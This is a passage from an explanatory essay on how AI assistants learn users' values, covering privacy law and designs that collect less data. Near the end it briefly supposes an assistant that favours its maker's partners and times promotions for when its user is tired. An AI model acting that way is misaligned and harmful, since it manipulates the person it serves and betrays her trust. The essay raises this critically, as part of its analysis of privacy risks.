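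The governments also rejected the Commission's plan for a single browser setting that websites would have to respect, which would have stopped repeated questions about tracking for at least six months. They prefer to keep separate requests, make a site wait four months before asking again, and exempt more uses from consent, including audience measurement. People would see fewer banners and tire of them less, but partly because sites would need their consent for fewer uses. None of this was law in early December 2026, and the European Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027.

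### Rules in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and state laws differ. California's consumer privacy act comes closest to addressing inference. Its definition of personal information includes any inference that a business uses to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes or behaviour. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see inferences a business has generated itself. But the right to deletion covers information the business collected from the consumer, so she may be able to see an inference about her character but not have it deleted.

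Virginia and several other states let people opt out of profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about loans and jobs. The opt-out would not cover a reminder to donate. Maryland limits the personal data a company can collect to what it reasonably needs for the product someone requested. That could restrict a donation assistant that logged every page its user visited, even if the user had agreed.

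Rules written for AI are less settled. Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law focused on transparency. Genasci Smith and her colleagues point out that such laws mostly apply to listed kinds of decisions, such as hiring and insurance, so they don't cover an agent that quietly favours its maker's partners. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would forbid agents from benefiting at their users' expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, though its AI cases have mostly concerned false advertising.

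These texts set out what companies must do, but not how often they comply. Even a company's policy may not match its practice, as the health details in ChatGPT's notes showed. Inferences are particularly hard to police because users have no reason to complain about conclusions they never see.

### People who never agreed and people who can't refuse

When the woman emails her sister about the rent, an assistant that reads the email learns about both of them. Her sister has seen no notice and has no settings to change. Asking the woman to approve each inference would make this worse in one respect, because she would be confirming or rejecting conclusions about her sister's finances. The GDPR generally requires a company to inform people whose data it gets from someone else, except where this would take disproportionate effort. A provider with millions of users' inboxes might well claim that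 exception.

Wearable devices extend the problem to people who have never written to the user. Klosowski (2026), in *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, argues that people who wear smart glasses, watches and pendants make a privacy choice for strangers, colleagues, friends and family as well as for themselves. A duty of loyalty to the owner doesn't protect these bystanders and could hurt them, since a loyal assistant might use what it learned about the owner's sister to the owner's advantage. Bystanders need limits that don't depend on the owner's consent, such as a rule that the assistant builds no profile of anyone but its user.

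Employees see the notice, but they may lose their jobs if they refuse. The GDPR treats consent as doubtful where there is a clear imbalance of power, so an employer usually needs another legal ground. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work reflects the same concern and applies whether or not workers agree. It also covers recruitment, where an employer can reject an applicant who objects. But the ban does not cover text or ordinary activity logs, so an employer could still try to infer from unfinished drafts that someone lacks commitment, and the worker would have to rely on data protection law.

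The right to access their data gives workers some power. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of the German news site netzpolitik.org, notes that Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. It also reports a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' data rights.

Children have even less say. When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's agreement for children under 16, though countries may lower that age to 13. US federal law requires a parent's agreement for data that such services collect from children under 13. A parent can judge whether a homework app should store her child's answers, but she can't foresee what it will infer from the child's pauses any better than she could from her own. She may also want the inference herself, to learn what her child won't tell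 her. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in schools, but the ban doesn't cover a parent who buys a similar system for the home.

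## Ways to learn values while collecting less

The law lets designers decide much of what an assistant does at home. They can make it ask questions instead of watching, keep its data on the user's own computer, or delete data it no longer needs. Asking seems the best place to start, because it can give much better evidence than watching and leaves less data behind. None of these designs fully protects users from an assistant that has information about their weaknesses.

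### How much one question is worth

Suppose an assistant has narrowed down why the woman closed the three donation pages to two equally likely explanations. Either she wants to give but lacks the will, or she has changed her mind. The assistant asks her which is right, and people answer such questions correctly 90% of the time. If she says she still wants to give, the probability of the first explanation rises from 50% to 90%.

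Suppose the assistant keeps watching instead, and each further evening favours one reading by only 55 to 45. Each evening multiplies the odds by 55/45, or about 1.22, so eleven evenings that all favoured the same reading would multiply them by about 9 and be worth as much as her answer. But evidence this weak is rarely so consistent. On average, the assistant would need about 88 evenings before either reading was eleven ahead, and that assumes the evenings are independent.

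Statisticians compare possible questions by their expected information gain. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) explains that information gain is how much an answer reduces uncertainty, measured as Shannon entropy. Here the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. The question removes 0.53 bits on average, and one more evening removes 0.007.

By the same measure, some questions are more useful than others. If a lapse, a change of mind, ambivalence and a conflict of values are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. "Have you decided against giving?" separates only the change of mind from the other three, so an accurate answer removes 0.81 bits on average. "What stopped you?" could remove all 2 bits.

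### Which questions repay their cost

Information gain doesn't account for the burden of answering a question. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) count a question's benefit over future tasks as well as the current one, then subtract penalties for the user's effort and for the risk of disclosing the information. If the penalties total 0.15 and the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05, the question is worth asking for four flights but not for one.

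The researchers tested this on 180 simulated users with ten tasks each, scoring each agent after deductions for effort and risk. An agent that asked nothing scored 6.29. An agent that asked everything scored 4.92, because 73% of its questions never proved useful. The selective method asked roughly four questions per user and scored 6.76, while a simpler rule that considered only the current task scored 6.66. The researchers chose the size of the deductions, and if these had been less than about two-fifths as large, asking everything would have beaten asking nothing. The simulated users also knew their own preferences exactly, which is easier when the preference is for an aisle seat than when it is a value.

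People often need a prompt to say what they want. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), AI models often came close to 100% success when users volunteered their preferences, but the paper notes that real users rarely do. General self-descriptions don't help much. *Drift* (2025) reports that a language model given people's descriptions of themselves and their wishes predicted their individual preferences only about 57% of the time.

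In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 ask people about their preferences. The 388 participants each spent five minutes either answering questions, writing a description of their views or labelling examples. Topics included which articles they would like to read and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 then predicted their judgments on new cases. Its predictions were often better after it had asked questions than after the other methods, and people found answering questions less work. The questions also raised considerations people hadn't thought of, so some of the answers may have been opinions formed on the spot.

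People may check an assistant's work less after it asks them questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant that either answered directly or asked two questions first. The people it questioned were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that broke a stated requirement. They were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The woman might accept a wrong conclusion about her giving because the assistant had asked her a sensible question about it.

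### Using a pause as a cue

A pause can help an assistant decide when to ask a question, even though it doesn't show what the person wants. *ProactiveVA* (2025) studied people using data-exploration software and traced their pauses and other difficulties to 105 separate problems. In 23 of these, people didn't know how the software worked. A program that treated every pause as doubt about the data would have misunderstood them, but an offer of help would have suited most cases.

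Waiting for people to request help works badly. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that often fewer than 10% of people taking a survey use the optional explanations. The paper's system used skin conductance and mouse movements to estimate when each of 32 people was struggling with a factual question, then offered an explanation. With well-timed offers, accuracy rose from 41% to 62%, and the share of cases where people needed help but didn't get it fell from 50.9% to 22.9%.

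Better timing does not justify using a skin sensor, which collects far more data than measuring a pause does. The donation page could instead run a timer in the browser, show one question that the woman can ignore, and then delete the time. This would interrupt slow readers more often, but they could glance at the question and move on.

Asking more questions will not always resolve a contradiction. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, distinguish an assistant that lacks data from one whose user wants different things on different days. They argue that the second assistant should stop looking for a single preference. They also suggest letting people limit the number of questions and correct a guess with replies like "only when I am alone". They have not tested these ideas, but a limit on questions would be easy to build.

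### Asking compared with sensing

Health researchers have directly compared asking people questions with passive sensing. In *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026) asked 133 people about their mood five times a day for two weeks while an app logged their location, calls and screen use. Predictions of negative mood based only on a person's own average were off by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale. A model that also used the phone data and the person's recent answers was off by 0.62. For positive mood, the model was no better than the person's average.

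Czyz, King and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Passive Sensing*, followed 102 young adults for eight weeks after a visit to an emergency department. Their answers to short surveys were good predictors of suicidal thoughts the next day. Data from a sensor wristband were poor predictors on their own and added little when combined with the answers.

These comparisons favour asking, partly because the outcome was also self-reported. A comparison for values would probably have the same bias, since the best available measure of a value is what someone says after thinking about it. Still, if sensors add so little to a few questions about mood, even though mood can affect how people move and use their phones, they seem unlikely to add much about values.

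Sensing does demand less of people than surveys do. Zhu's original participants skipped about 30% of their surveys. In *Anything that would help is a positive development*, a study of people with and without diabetes, phones failed to record 9.1% of movement data and 14.4% of location data, but more of the survey data was missing. Still, people can keep answering surveys for months. In *Acceptability of Personal Sensing Among People With Alcohol Use Disorder*, participants were asked to complete four surveys a day for three months. They completed 79.8% of them and answered at least one on 94.1% of days. An assistant that asked one question a week would demand far less of its user.

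A system can also learn from what people do anyway, and each action can take less time than answering a question. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed signals for a robot. They took about 27 seconds to answer each query and 9 seconds for each action they took while exploring the options. But they took nearly five times as many actions as they answered queries, so exploring took longer overall. Recording what people do in a tool made for the purpose is also much less intrusive than logging their ordinary lives.

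### Stating wishes in words

Instead of answering questions, someone can state a wish once and let a system apply it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add such wishes to the formula that ranks a feed:

score = engagement score + w × fit with the request

The engagement score comes from past behaviour, and w sets how much the request counts. Carroll and colleagues had a large language model make 220,000 example judgments about films, then trained a faster model to imitate it, because having the large model judge every item against every request would be far too slow. A request can be a standing rule, such as no political content after 8pm, so someone can decide in the afternoon what she wants to see when she is tired that evening.

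In the study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes looking for films with CTRL-Rec and eight minutes with only the usual filters. On seven-point scales, they rated CTRL-Rec higher for ease of expressing their preferences (6.2 versus 3.2) and for satisfaction (5.7 versus 4.9). They reported about the same effort with both and marked a similar share of the films as interesting. The study didn't measure whether anyone later watched those films, and people can leave a film that interests them unwatched for months.

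As built, CTRL-Rec improves control much more than privacy. It still used each person's film ratings, because people state only a few of their preferences and the system has to infer the rest. The platform therefore keeps its record of people's behaviour and also gets a statement of what they want. If someone asks it to hide anything about alcohol, the platform may learn more from that request than from months of clicks.

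### Keeping the data on the device

A local assistant may observe just as much, but its maker doesn't receive the recordings. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built one called Coco in *Deep Personalization*. A language model on the user's machine reads screenshots, writes notes on what the user is doing, and uses the General User Model's method to turn those notes into longer-lasting statements. Coco offers help when it predicts the user wants it, and adjusts to whether the user accepts.

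Ten people used Coco for a week, and a score for how well its suggestions matched what they wanted rose from 0.20 to 0.52. A score of 1 would mean no unwelcome suggestions and no missed needs. Six of the ten got no suggestions they found helpful on the first day, but all six got some later. The researchers collected only counts of helpful suggestions, unhelpful suggestions and requests for help. The score is probably too high, because a need counted as missed only if the person asked for help. It also measures whether Coco interrupted at a good moment, which is much easier to learn than what someone values.

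Coco's local training data include screenshots, so anyone who gets into the computer could find those as well as its notes. When Coco decides to help, it passes its notes to a separate agent that does the work and can search the rest of Coco's memory. If that agent runs on a company's servers, some conclusions leave the computer even though the screenshots stay. Those conclusions may be more sensitive than the screenshots, as participants in a privacy hackathon run by OpenAI (2026) pointed out. One team there proposed an untested program on the user's device that would limit an agent to stated purposes and could block a request for data or answer it with invented data.

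A new assistant also needs general information about how people behave before it has any data on its user, and companies usually get this from other people's logs. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), an assistant learns general patterns from simulated users, then adapts to the real user on her device. This avoids using other people's logs, but the assistant starts with the assumptions about people built into the language model that simulates them.

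### Keeping conclusions and discarding traces

An assistant could delete the record of the three evenings and keep only a note, such as "wants to give, but not before her sister's rent is paid". A later model could then draw no new conclusions from her pauses, but she would lose evidence she might need to dispute the note. Keeping a one-line reason with each note, such as "closed the page on three evenings", would be a fair compromise.

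Notes should also expire. The note about the rent could expire after a month unless she renewed it, which would give the assistant a reason to ask whether it was still true. Anyone who got hold of the notes would see a month of her life instead of several years.

A user can correct a note only if she can read it. Shao and colleagues recommend letting users inspect, edit and reset what an assistant has learned, but Coco shows that this depends on the method. One version of Coco retrains part of the model, which leaves nothing a user could read. Another keeps a list of rules in plain language, which she could delete one by one. In tests with simulated preferences, the readable rules scored higher with two of three models (0.48 against 0.46, and 0.43 against 0.31) and slightly lower with the third (0.32 against 0.35). These results give designers little reason to prefer the retrained version.

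Deleting an inferred rule may not be enough, because an assistant that is still watching the person can infer it again. To avoid this, the assistant would need to remember that the person rejected the rule, and a list of rejected rules is sensitive too.

### Learning from a crowd

Differential privacy, a well-known technique for protecting people whose data help train a shared model, adds random noise so that no result depends much on any one person. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

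Suppose a charity wants to know how many visitors left its page because they misunderstood the price. Each visitor's browser reports the truth with 75% probability and the opposite otherwise. One report shifts the odds about that visitor by a factor of only 3 (ε is about 1.1). With 10,000 visitors, the errors nearly cancel out, and the charity can estimate the share to within about two percentage points.

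Federated learning trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a server, which averages them. Those changes can still reveal something about a person, so engineers may add differentially private noise to them.

Both techniques hide one person's data among many people's, but her own assistant deals only with her. If it received only the noisy report, it would be wrong a quarter of the time, and repeating the question would gradually reveal the truth as the noise averaged out. If it receives the true answer, differential privacy hides nothing from it. A shared model might also learn that people who abandon a donation page three times are usually short of money, and her assistant could then apply that to her even if she had never contributed data.

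The techniques are more useful to the charity. If it learned that its form confuses people, it could fix the form for everyone without knowing who had hesitated.

### Learning when to share

An assistant that books tables or opens accounts must decide what to tell other people about its user. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues) proposes a system, ARIEL, that reuses the user's past decisions instead of asking every time. ARIEL describes each request by the five features used in contextual integrity and looks for earlier requests that differ in at most one of them.

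ARIEL uses a language model to rank the items that differ between a new request and an earlier one, for instance by how sensitive they are, then applies a fixed rule to decide. If a user let a bank have her full social security number to open an account, the bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. If she refused to give a hospital part of it, the hospital can't have all of it. When no earlier decision settles the request, ARIEL asks her.

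Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on survey answers about sharing data from smart speakers and student records. On the student records, ARIEL with GPT-5 scored 84.8% at recognising sharing that people would approve. GPT-5 without ARIEL, given the same past decisions and the option to say it was unsure, scored 74.4%, so ARIEL's error was 40.6% lower. But ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests and would have sent the other 47% back to the user.

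When GPT-5 had to decide every request, it scored 74.0% overall and 82.0% on the requests that ARIEL decided. Roughly three-quarters of ARIEL's lead over this version of GPT-5 therefore came from leaving out the hard requests. Knowing when to ask is valuable, but a user who still had to answer nearly half the requests might soon stop reading them.

People's contradictions also explained 5 of the 20 mistakes the researchers examined. One person had refused to share bank details for making transactions, then approved sharing them for no stated purpose. When earlier decisions conflict, ARIEL follows the majority, much as noisy rationality treats a person's most frequent choice as her preference. Flemings and colleagues suggest referring such conflicts to the user instead. ARIEL also can't detect when someone's preferences have changed, and its design assumes that no request is meant to trick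 it. It limits what an assistant shares without limiting the information the assistant has.

### What a private model of weaknesses still allows

Suppose all of this works, and the woman's laptop holds an accurate note that she gives in to appeals when she is tired, and no company has seen it. The assistant itself could still use the note against her. An update might make it promote its maker's partners, and it could time the promotions for when she is tired without sending any data anywhere. Her husband could make her unlock the laptop and ask the assistant how to persuade her. The police could seize the laptop, or a thief could steal it. Encryption may stop the thief, but not someone who can force her to unlock the laptop.

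| Design | Harm it removes or reduces | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Constant observation, and the holding back it causes | Leading questions, and misuse of the answers |
| Wishes in words | Having a feed ignore what she says she wants | The platform's log, which now includes her wishes |
| Local storage | Routine access by the company | Manipulation by the assistant, coercion and seizure |
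| Expiry and editing | New conclusions from old traces, and lasting mistakes | Misuse of whatever is still there |
| Differential privacy and federated learning | Exposure through a shared model | Everything her own assistant knows |
| ARIEL | Some disclosures she would refuse | Trick requests, and misuse by the assistant |

One advantage of storing data locally is that a user would usually notice if her laptop were seized, whereas a company might hand over her records without her knowing. A legal duty of loyalty would restrain the assistant's maker from manipulating her, but it would not restrain her husband. Shao and colleagues warn that others could turn an assistant like Coco into a surveillance tool, and say that anyone who deploys one must get explicit, informed and revocable consent. However, someone under pressure at home or at work may not be free to refuse.

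People accept some of the same risks when they keep diaries, but a diary can't choose when to act or answer a stranger's questions about its owner. The objection therefore seems right about models of people's weaknesses, though it has less force against a record of their wishes, which is often all that an assistant needs. For example, the woman could ask the assistant on Sunday to remind her on Saturday morning to give. It would store only the reminder and wouldn't need to know that her resolve fails at nine in the evening.

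A manipulator would learn much less from that reminder than from a note that she gives in when she is tired. But anyone who found the reminder would still learn which charity she cares about. If her husband or her government opposes that charity, that knowledge alone could put her in danger, and she would be safest if the assistant kept no record.
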